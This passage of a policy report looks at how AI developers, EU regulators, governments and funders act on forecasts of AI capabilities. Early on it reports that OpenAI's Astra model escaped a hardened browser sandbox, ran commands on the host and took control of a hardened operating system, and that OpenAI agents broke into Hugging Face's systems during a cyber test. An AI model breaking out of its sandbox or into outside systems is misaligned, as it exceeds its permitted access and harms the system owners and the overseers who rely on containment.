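On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Critical is the highest level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI based the announcement on several days of test results and expert opinions (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

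Before it knew whether Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stronger security requirements, and extended its monitoring for risky actions to every use of the model as an agent. It kept testing, and on 1 September, 25 days later, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the host computer, and had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

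It is easy to credit the Astra finding with too much, because OpenAI was also responding to an accident. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both events, and together with OpenAI's other posts it allows a rough separation of the responses:

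| Step | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Temporary shutdown of the service that ran code during training, from 20 July | Hugging Face break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Both |
| Pause of Astra work without the stronger security, and monitoring of all Astra use with tools | Possible Critical capability |

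OpenAI's steps in the last row are the best public example of a developer acting on a possibility before confirming it. They are consistent with the cost-loss rule, but OpenAI gave no probability. "Cannot rule out" would be true at a probability of 3% or 60%, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the decision was.

OpenAI's data give some idea of how much a pause disrupts research. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. A pause is less disruptive when the chips can be used for other work, so it is justified at a lower probability. Reusing chips doesn't remove all of the disruption, however. OpenAI says that the stronger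 security caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

The decision also concerned an existing model, so OpenAI was acting on an uncertain measurement rather than a forecast. A forecast might have helped earlier. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still paused because OpenAI hadn't finished moving them to secure environments. The protections evidently took longer to prepare than the few days of warning the tests gave. OpenAI had been treating models as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical, since February. If it had a probability distribution then for when a model would reach Critical, it could have compared the early quantiles with the time needed to build the environments. Whether it did so is not public.

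Anthropic has also acted on doubt about whether one of its models had reached a threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risks of misaligned AI. Anthropic admitted that this level of capability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had committed to do when it released Opus 4.5. As with Astra, the developer didn't say how much doubt there was.

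### Buying computing capacity

Developers have to order computing capacity long before they know how much of it customers will pay for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this a "real dilemma" at a New York Times conference in December 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported his concern that data centres can take several years to set up while the growth of AI's economic value is uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* reported that he called the problem a "cone of uncertainty".

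TechYes' *Anthropic ai bubble warning* describes an interview in which Amodei expected Anthropic to end 2025 with $8 billion to $10 billion in revenue but did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. Data centres take one to two years to build, so Anthropic had to decide then how much capacity it would need in 2027. It would lose customers to competitors if it had too little and could go bankrupt if it had too much.

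In early 2026 he gave an example of how sensitive this decision is. The Decoder quotes him imagining a purchase of $1 trillion of computing capacity starting at the end of 2027. If revenue came to even $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company. The $1 trillion matches the revenue Anthropic would have if it grew tenfold in each of the two years after 2025, from about $10 billion. The table shows how other growth rates would affect the result.

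| Growth after 2025 | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1,000 billion |
| 8.9-fold in both years | about $800 billion |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion |

If growth slows slightly, from 10-fold to 8.9-fold a year, revenue comes to Amodei's $800 billion. If growth arrives a year late, the shortfall is far larger, because the company has a tenth of the revenue it planned for. His warning that a one-year error could mean bankruptcy is therefore plausible for a company that commits all its expected revenue to computing capacity, but a company that bought less could survive the same error.

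Even a perfect capability forecast would leave demand for AI uncertain. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Amodei said that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" could arrive within one to two years, but that trillions in revenue might take another one or two years to follow, or conceivably five, though he was sceptical of five. A medicine that AI discovers, for example, would still have to be manufactured and approved by regulators. Adding the two ranges gives two to seven years, or 2028 to 2033. A buyer of computing capacity needs a forecast band for demand, and the band for a time horizon or benchmark score is only one input to it.

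A company could use the newsvendor rule to turn such a band into an order. If a unit of unused capacity costs three times as much as a unit of missing capacity, the company should buy enough to meet the 25% quantile of forecast demand. A risk of bankruptcy would reduce the order further. Amodei's reasoning has this form, but he hasn't attached a probability to his range or said which point in it Anthropic bought for.

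In *"It surprised us"*, Clubic (2026) reported Amodei as saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year. Over one quarter, an annualised rate of 80-fold means only threefold growth, compared with 1.8-fold in the plan. Demand at the end of March would therefore have been about 1.7 times what Anthropic had prepared for.

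Growth from $8–10 billion to $20–50 billion is roughly two- to sixfold, so a plan for tenfold growth would have exceeded the range Amodei gave in December. Anthropic may have deliberately bought extra capacity, or Amodei may have been describing different things in different interviews. A single quarter isn't enough to show that the range was wrong, since threefold growth followed by none would still fall inside it.

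Of these cases, this one comes closest to a developer acting on a forecast band. Amodei described the range before the outcome was known and said the purchase depended on that range. But the case doesn't show how a particular range led to a particular order, or provide evidence that a narrower range would have led Anthropic to buy a different amount.

### What internal documents would show

Outsiders rarely see developers' internal forecasts, and what a company publishes may not reflect how it makes decisions. It could use full probability distributions every week and publish only deadlines, or publish an elaborate framework and decide by instinct. Anthropic acknowledged "input from expert forecasters" in choosing which dangerous capabilities its 2025 policy would cover, but this doesn't show what the forecasters predicted or whether their uncertainty affected the choice.

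Several kinds of document could settle the question if they dated from before the decision:

- a safeguard plan that gives a distribution over crossing dates, an estimate of the lead time and the quantile that determined the start date
- a test schedule with the calculated chance that a model passes a threshold between two tests
- a proposal to buy computing capacity that compares the cost of shortage and excess at several levels of demand
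- minutes showing that executives changed a plan when the range widened, even though the median stayed the same

The last would be the strongest evidence, because a plan based on the median alone would not have changed.

Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. At least 200 employees must receive each unredacted Risk Report, and in some cases outside reviewers must too. Anthropic asks those reviewers to comment publicly on whether a report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. These reviewers could also say whether Anthropic used a probability distribution, and whether it affected a decision, without revealing the forecast itself. The EU Code of Practice may make more information available, since it asks developers to estimate when their models will reach higher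 risk tiers.

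## What regulators and governments do with capability forecasts

Developers send the estimates requested under the EU's Code of Practice to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. Governments looking further ahead at AI have mostly used scenarios without probabilities. Officials have requested, discussed and published forecasts, but there is no known case of a regulator deciding differently because of an uncertainty band.

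### The estimate in the EU Code

The Code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and developers that sign can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which doesn't itself mention timelines. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and notes that xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

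Zacherl (2025) reproduces the *Code of Practice* on an unofficial website. Each signatory with an advanced model writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework defines systemic risk tiers for each risk, which must be measurable and include at least one tier higher than any the company's models have reached.

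Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), the company must also estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts or work with other developers. The company must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

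The word "may" apparently allows a company to submit a single date and a paragraph on why the date is uncertain. A company that submits a range doesn't have to attach a probability, so the AI Office could receive "between 2027 and 2029" without knowing whether that is a 50% or a 95% range.

This crossing date is for one company's best model, not the whole frontier. It depends on when the company trains its next model and how much computing power it uses. The company knows its plans better than any outside forecaster and can change them. Under the Code's recitals, the AI Office should treat what companies submit about future developments as "subject to change", so a wrong estimate does not breach a commitment.

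The AI Office gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days of the company confirming it. Companies are required to publish only summaries, and only "as necessary".

A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, one of its models is likely to develop materially different capabilities. A year is a long time for this kind of estimate, because at the 130-day doubling time from the earlier worked example, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why, which would let the AI Office track how each company's forecasts change over time.

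#### Where the estimate could affect a decision

Several other parts of the Code depend on what future models will be able to do.

| Part of the Code | What the company must do | Where a forecast comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3 | Reassess its framework | Consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months |
| Measure 4.1 | Add a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable | Allow for capability improvements after the assessment |
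| Measure 4.2 | Act before going ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be | Judge what is foreseeable, and how soon |
| Measure 6.1 | Decide which attackers its security must withstand | Consider expected as well as current capabilities |
| Measure 7.2 | Justify going ahead with a model | List the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |

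Measure 4.2 comes closest to making a forecast trigger action, but the Code doesn't specify a probability for "reasonably foreseeable" or a number of months for "soon". Suppose a company estimates a 15% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and doesn't have the safeguards for it. It could argue that reaching the tier is not reasonably foreseeable, and wait. But if the safeguards cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, the company should start on them now under the cost-loss rule, because 15% is more than a tenth.

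The Code also doesn't require companies to say how long safeguards take to build, only to describe in broad terms which ones each tier would need. The AI Office could learn that a company sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier by January and still not know whether the company should already have started building the safeguards. If each framework included a median and a 90% quantile for the preparation time, officials could compare that time with the forecast.

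Measure 3.5 connects the estimate to monitoring of models already on the market. Companies must carry out appropriate monitoring to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable. For timelines, they need only use "best efforts" to gather relevant information. The Code's examples of monitoring include running bug bounties and watching public forums and known malware.

Monitoring can reveal that a model is closer to the next tier than tests suggested, for instance because users have given it better tools and got it to carry out longer attacks. But monitoring gives little evidence of how much better the next model will be. To estimate that, a company needs forecasts of things like computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Measure 3.1 mentions such forecasts as one optional way to gather information about a risk.

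None of these measures requires anyone to score the estimates once the outcome is known. The closest requirement is that the safety margin must allow for the limits of risk assessments, with the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" given as one example. A company whose past estimates were always too late should arguably have a wider margin, but nobody has to work out how late they were. A time range also can't be checked for coverage without a stated probability.

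### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a more precise answer could look like. It is a model document for developers, based mainly on the Code, and METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code and isn't necessarily METR's idea of a perfect framework. The section on timelines is a form with blanks. For each risk, the company fills in:

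- the probability that it will develop a model above its current highest tier within a stated number of months
- the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date
- its justification, its underlying assumptions and the main sources of uncertainty

This goes further than the Code. The 10th percentile is especially useful because some of the template's safeguards must be ready before the company develops a model at the higher tier. One is protection against theft, since thieves could steal a model that the company never releases. Other safeguards, such as identity checks on users who want advanced hacking help, must be ready only before release. The company can plan for a later quantile for these, because it can hold the model back if they are late.

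METR's example tiers are concrete enough to forecast. A model reaches the tier for AI research if, half the time, it can complete realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers. METR last updated the template in August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Suppose a company with a similar model had filled in the template that week, using the time horizon as a rough stand-in for the first condition. The time horizon would have had to double 1.8 more times to reach eight hours. At METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, that would have happened in mid-August 2026. At the faster doubling time since 2024, about four months, it would have happened in mid-March 2026.

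Both dates were probably too late for the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, although the estimate is uncertain and the true figure may not exceed eight hours. A company that had used March and August as its 10th and 90th percentiles would also have left out the error in the starting level. If GPT-5's true horizon had been twice the estimate, both dates would have been earlier by a full doubling time, or four to seven months.

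### What signatories have published

xAI (2026) has a public framework that follows the Code closely in places. It covers how xAI identifies, analyses and accepts risks, what safeguards it uses and how it responds to incidents, and none of these sections estimates when a model will reach a higher tier. The framework mentions "forecasting of general trends" only as one of many ways to gather information. Its description of monitoring includes the Code's purpose of finding out whether a risk has become unacceptable, but leaves out the purpose of informing timelines.

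xAI may have made an estimate without publishing it. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, and a company could reasonably keep its expectations about future models out of the public version because competitors would like to know them.

OpenAI has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May as an explanation of how the company's safety practices fit new legal requirements. The document is both the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code and the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. The California law requires large developers to explain how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, but not to say when they expect one to reach it.

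If the AI Office receives estimates worded like the "plausible, as soon as early 2027" in Anthropic's public roadmap, it will be hard to tell afterwards whether they were accurate.

Even good estimates would be hard to compare across companies because each company defines its own tiers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over, and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For timelines, the choices worth disclosing would include the definition of the next tier, whether internal models count, and which statistic any single date represents.

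Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrections. The documents it demands could include the calculation behind an estimate. Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies, where they might see forecasts that never appear in a framework.

### The idea of pooled forecasts

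The signatories and the AI Office meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. The Forecasting Research Institute presented on forecasting at the taskforce's meeting on 27 March 2026. One idea was to pool anonymous forecasts that signatories would submit twice a year. Signatories asked what this would mean for compliance.

The Code only partly settles those questions. It explicitly allows estimates to take account of aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other developers, so a company could cite the pooled result. But Measure 1.1 concerns the company's own models and tiers. A company a year behind the leader, or one that has just bought twice as many chips, would still have to explain how its date differs from the pooled one.

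Companies may be more candid in a pooled forecast if no one can trace an answer back to them. A forecast every six months would also be less outdated by the time it was replaced than an annual one. With a 130-day doubling time, capabilities grow about 2.6-fold in six months. Anonymity may be hard to guarantee, though. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and in a group of five it may be easy to guess who gave an unusual answer.

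The organisers would have to write a common question, because averaging dates for different tiers would produce a meaningless number. They would also have to decide whether to ask about each company's own models or about the first model from any company, because the answers can differ widely. Suppose five companies each have a 15% chance of reaching some capability within a year. The probability that at least one of them reaches it is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, if their chances are independent, but 15% if they would all succeed or all fail together. The average of the five forecasts is 15% in both cases. A regulator that has to be ready for the first dangerous model therefore can't rely on the average alone, and also needs to know how closely the companies' progress is linked.

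The AI Office had not announced a decision on the idea by early November 2026. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the discussion without mentioning forecasts. At the meeting, the AI Office presented ways to analyse how people use models after release. These analyses could inform timelines under Measure 3.5, but the summary describes their purpose as assessing risk.

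In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed interpretation of a different part of the Code. It covers who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and check its risk management, and includes a checklist for companies. A similar guide to Measure 1.1 could settle whether a range needs a probability and whether a pooled forecast is enough.

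### Decisions that regulators make themselves

The AI Office also has to decide which models to regulate, how many people to hire and when to revise its rules. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter published recommendations on all three, and Zacherl reproduces them.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single calculations) to train it. Only a handful of models had exceeded that threshold when the Act was adopted, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, or make it easy for developers to contest the presumption.

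In 2025, Kumar and Manning published a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. The interval looks wide, but its width hardly matters for some decisions. If the AI Office can examine only 20 models in depth, it needs a different rule or many more staff whether there are 103 models or 306. Even the low end doesn't settle the chairs' concern about the number of companies, because 15 companies with seven models each would account for 105 models.

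The same paper suggests a rule that depends less on the forecast. If the threshold covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator that distrusts long-range forecasts can choose this kind of relative threshold, but developers then have more trouble predicting whether a model will be covered.

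The chairs also wanted the safety chapter reviewed at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Regular reviews make rules predictable, but each version has to remain suitable until the next review. If the doubling time is within the worked example's 80% range of 89 to 190 days, the time horizon would grow between 14-fold and about 300-fold in two years. A rule that names a specific capability could still be sensible after growth at the slow end of that range but badly out of date after growth at the fast end.

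The chairs worried that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier and think about what it meant for the Office's work, because its talented but small staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on advanced AI, and backed a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. Forecasts from every signatory will be of little use to the Office unless its staff have time to compare them.

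### Governments that use scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, developed five scenarios for 2030 and first outlined them before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Each scenario combines different answers to five open questions: how capable AI will be, who will own and control it, how safe it will be, how widely people will use it, and how countries will cooperate or compete.

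In one scenario, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open models, which lead to serious accidents and misuse. In another, narrower systems controlled by technology firms displace workers and provoke a public backlash. In a third, there are many moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle to contain widespread misuse. In the fourth, one AI system becomes so general that nobody can test it for all its uses. In the fifth, AI disappoints its investors and users.

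The Office presents the scenarios as a way for policymakers to explore what might happen and test their plans, not as predictions. An official can check how a proposed law would work in each scenario and look for changes that would make it fail in fewer of them, much as in robust decision making. Planners who use this method often avoid probabilities on purpose, because people who see that one scenario has a 40% chance tend to prepare for it and ignore the rest.

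Giving such stories probabilities also raises a mathematical problem, because each added detail makes a story less probable, even as it makes it more vivid. If each of the five uncertainties had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and the five stories would cover five of them. Their probabilities would add up to nearly 100% only if the Office happened to pick the most likely combinations.

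Nobody can score the scenarios, because the Office never said how likely they were. Measured AI capabilities have risen quickly since 2023, which makes the disappointing scenario look less likely, but this doesn't count for or against the Office.

#### Paths that could have probabilities

More than 100 experts produced the second International AI Safety Report for governments ahead of a summit in India. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the experts consider it plausible that by 2030 progress could plateau near current levels, slow down, stay steady or accelerate dramatically. In their view, huge investments show that developers expect further gains, but shortages of energy, data or chips could slow them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has described nearly the same four trajectories to 2030, in which progress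 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

These paths differ from the British stories in a way that matters for decisions. They cover nearly all the possibilities and barely overlap, so a forecaster could give each one a probability. One version of the worked example had a 10% chance that the frontier never reaches 167 hours. If we label doubling times below 89 days "accelerates", times above 190 days "slows" and the case of no crossing "stalls", that version gives:

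| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Accelerates | 9% |
| Continues | 72% |
| Slows | 9% |
| Stalls | 10% |

A government could use the same four paths even if it disputed these numbers or moved the boundaries. It could give the public the plain descriptions and use the probabilities to decide how many testers to hire. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Its question caused confusion, so a government would have to word its own carefully.

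Leaving out probabilities is easier to defend in the international report than in an agency's hiring plan. The report has to be acceptable to experts and governments that disagree, and it informs many decisions with different consequences. If its authors had given a single probability for acceleration, the figure might have hidden their disagreement, but they could have published the range of their estimates instead.

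### The United States

Congress has asked for AI forecasts in at least one law. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. Its tasks include analysing the forecast trajectory, over several time horizons, of AI models that could lead to artificial general intelligence, and comparing it with the progress of rival countries. The committee is due to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The law also requires it to work on a strategy for adopting such systems, so the same body is supposed to make the forecast and recommend how the armed forces should respond. If it publishes quantiles and ties a recommendation to one of them, that would be better evidence of a government using a forecast band than anything in the EU so far.

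From January 2027, California's law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, which currently depends on computing power. This implicitly calls for foresight, but only one year ahead, and an error lasts for a year at most. The two-year cycle that the EU chairs suggested would take less effort but require forecasts two years ahead.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough

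Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that these estimates can't provide one.

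Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability of AI causing human extinction can only come from people's judgement. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, and nothing similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can use physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses with a false air of precision, and point out that informed people's guesses differ enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

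A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because it comes from more ordinary events. Exaggerated small probabilities are also very hard to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 3% chance, and the true chance is 1%. On average, one event will happen, but there is an 8% chance that three or more will, which would make the forecaster look accurate. If the forecaster had said 50% and the true chance had been 30%, the results would almost certainly reveal the error.

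#### How far this applies to capabilities

Capability forecasts avoid some of these problems. Forecasters can extend the trend in METR's chart, and they can soon check a forecast of next year's time horizon against the result. The probabilities that matter for preparing safeguards are often between 5% and 50%, where errors are easier to detect. However, forecasts of the same trend are related, so they provide much less evidence of accuracy than forecasts of 100 unrelated events would.

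The objection is stronger for more distant forecasts and vaguer milestones. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was December 2030, while the LEAP panel's unconditional median was about 2057. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of 26 years. Forecasters have no trend in measured "general intelligence" to extend, so they rely mostly on judgement. A regulator that wanted to ban a type of AI research because of one of these medians would have trouble explaining to the people affected why it had not used the other.

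The estimates under the EU Code fall somewhere in between. They concern one company's next tier, which may be a year or two away and is supposed to be measurable, but the public can't inspect them. That secrecy seems acceptable if the AI Office uses the estimates to decide which company to visit first or which tests to prepare. If it used a confidential probability to stop a company from selling a model, Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification would fully apply. Under the Code, the case for stopping a release would normally rest on tests and other evidence about the model itself, so it wouldn't have to depend on the forecast.

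#### The replies

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government's decisions imply probabilities even if it doesn't state them. If a safeguard costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, a government that doesn't prepare it is acting as though the chance of needing it is below 10%. Stating the number at least lets others challenge it. The Code's term "reasonably foreseeable" also requires a judgement about probability, but one that is harder to check.

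Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, are useful whoever the attacker is. This approach works well for cheap measures with several benefits, but it doesn't help much with an expensive safeguard that is useful only if a particular capability arrives. In that case, the government still has to estimate how likely the capability is.

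Defenders of forecasting also say that a probability can be informative without a full model behind it. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued this in 2024, before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared. If someone's 20% forecasts have come true about 20% of the time on many subjects, their next 20% forecast deserves some weight even if it rests partly on intuition. But a record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI, where the same forecasters have sometimes been badly wrong about the speed of progress.

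Governments already rely on judgements of this kind in intelligence work. American intelligence analysts work to a standard in which "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance, and their British counterparts have a similar scale. Ministers and presidents use these assessments to make serious decisions, though most of the assessments have no formal model behind them. But an elected leader usually has to defend the decision on wider grounds, and a capability forecast could likewise inform a decision without being its only justification. If an AI Office adopted such a scale for the estimates it receives, it would at least know what probability each company meant by a word like "plausible".

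## How funders use timeline distributions

Foundations that fund AI safety work have to choose between projects that help within months and projects that take years. They also have to choose between spending their money now and investing it to fund more work later. Both choices depend on how likely powerful AI is to arrive early, late or in between.

### How planning for the median can go wrong

Suppose a foundation has $20 million for two projects. One improves security at AI companies with existing methods. The first $10 million spent on it brings 12 points of benefit if powerful AI arrives before 2029, 4 if it arrives from 2029 to 2034, and 2 if it arrives later. The other project trains new researchers. Its first $10 million brings nothing if powerful AI arrives before 2029 and 10 points if it arrives in 2029 or later. A second $10 million spent on either project adds half as much as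 the first.

| Use of the $20 million | Before 2029 (30% chance) | 2029–2034 (40%) | 2035 or later (30%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on security | 18 | 6 | 3 | 8.7 |
| Half on each | 12 | 14 | 12 | 12.8 |
| All on training | 0 | 15 | 15 | 10.5 |

Splitting the money gives a 22% higher expected benefit than spending it all on training. Spending everything on training is the best plan if arrival falls between 2029 and 2034, the period that contains the median, but it has a 30% chance of achieving nothing. If the relative probabilities of the two later periods stay the same, splitting the money is best whenever the chance of arrival before 2029 is between about 13% and 58%.

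The foundation could also wait. At a return of 8% a year, its money would grow by 59% in six years. If money is useless once AI arrives, and a dollar buys as much safety work later as now, waiting six years is better only if the chance of arrival in that time is below 37%.

### A model of spending over time

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model of this choice. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research (x) and on influence over AI developers (y). Research includes technical knowledge and trained researchers, and influence ranges from personal contacts to laws. Money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change at these rates:

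- Money: rM − x − y, where r is the rate of return
- Research: x^a · R^b − kR, where k is how quickly research becomes outdated
- Influence: c · y^f · I^g − hI, where h is how quickly influence fades and c falls as more groups compete for it

The exponents a and f are below 1, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. When a is 0.3, its central value, doubling research spending makes research accumulate only 23% faster. The exponents b and g control whether progress gets easier or harder as the funder accumulates more of each.

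Research and influence together determine preparedness. The probability that AI goes well, Q, follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises:

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

The model uses p(t), the predictive distribution for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, to weight preparedness at each date by the probability that it will be needed then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, mainly accounts for the chance that another catastrophe makes the work useless. Users supply two points on their distribution, such as the 25% and 50% quantiles, and the program fits a lognormal curve through them.

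The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. Timelines matter most when the problem is hard. Extra preparedness achieves little at the bottom of an S-shaped curve, so a funder with decades left can do better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part.

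In the model, the best rate of spending is higher if the discount rate is higher, and lower if capital grows more slowly. The model can also include a "fire alarm", a period when the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend quickly. If the funder can spend 20% of its money during a one-year alarm, the value of the objective rises by 56%. Surprisingly, an alarm also increases the best rate of spending beforehand.

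The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes the model's poor treatment of research that other people pay for as its biggest weakness. One reader objected that the 2% discount rate was too high and found it odd that spending peaked after the most likely arrival date for AGI. The late peak is less odd given that most of the probability in a lognormal distribution lies after the most likely date.

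In the simpler model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. A funder certain of a 2030 median could therefore get 5% from this model and 35% from the other. Both models support spending faster when AGI is likely to arrive sooner, but neither is reliable enough to set a budget.

Assuming that capital will grow smoothly is also risky. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) raises a similar concern about funders whose wealth depends on AI companies. If AI progress stalls, the value of these companies could collapse, and funders who had saved money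 in case advanced AI arrived late might lose it in that case.

### What funders say and what they have changed

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher there, wrote a draft report that estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. She based the amount needed partly on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The report gave a full distribution with a median of about 2050, and two years later she moved her median to about 2040. Her forecasts don't by themselves show that the funder changed any grants.

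Coefficient Giving's recent statements connect its spending more directly to timelines. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The head of this work says that her timelines have shortened and that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, but gives no probabilities.

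Shorter timelines are only one of her reasons for the increase. She also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to have time to hire and plan so they are ready to use them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the funder's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, so some of the growth in AI grants may have happened even without shorter timelines. Its biosecurity grants more than doubled that year, from $30 million to $65 million.

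Coefficient Giving's change in how it finds projects is better evidence that timelines affect its funding, because its staff identify both the cause and something they gave up. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they say that as their timelines shortened, they put more effort into creating organisations to fill gaps for which they had received no good applications. This takes more staff time per dollar, so they closed an open call for proposals. However, shorter timelines could mean a change in the median, the early quantiles or a general impression.

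Coefficient Giving has also set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. Its other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across different arrival dates. This resembles the split in the worked example, but the funder doesn't say how much money it allocates to each period.

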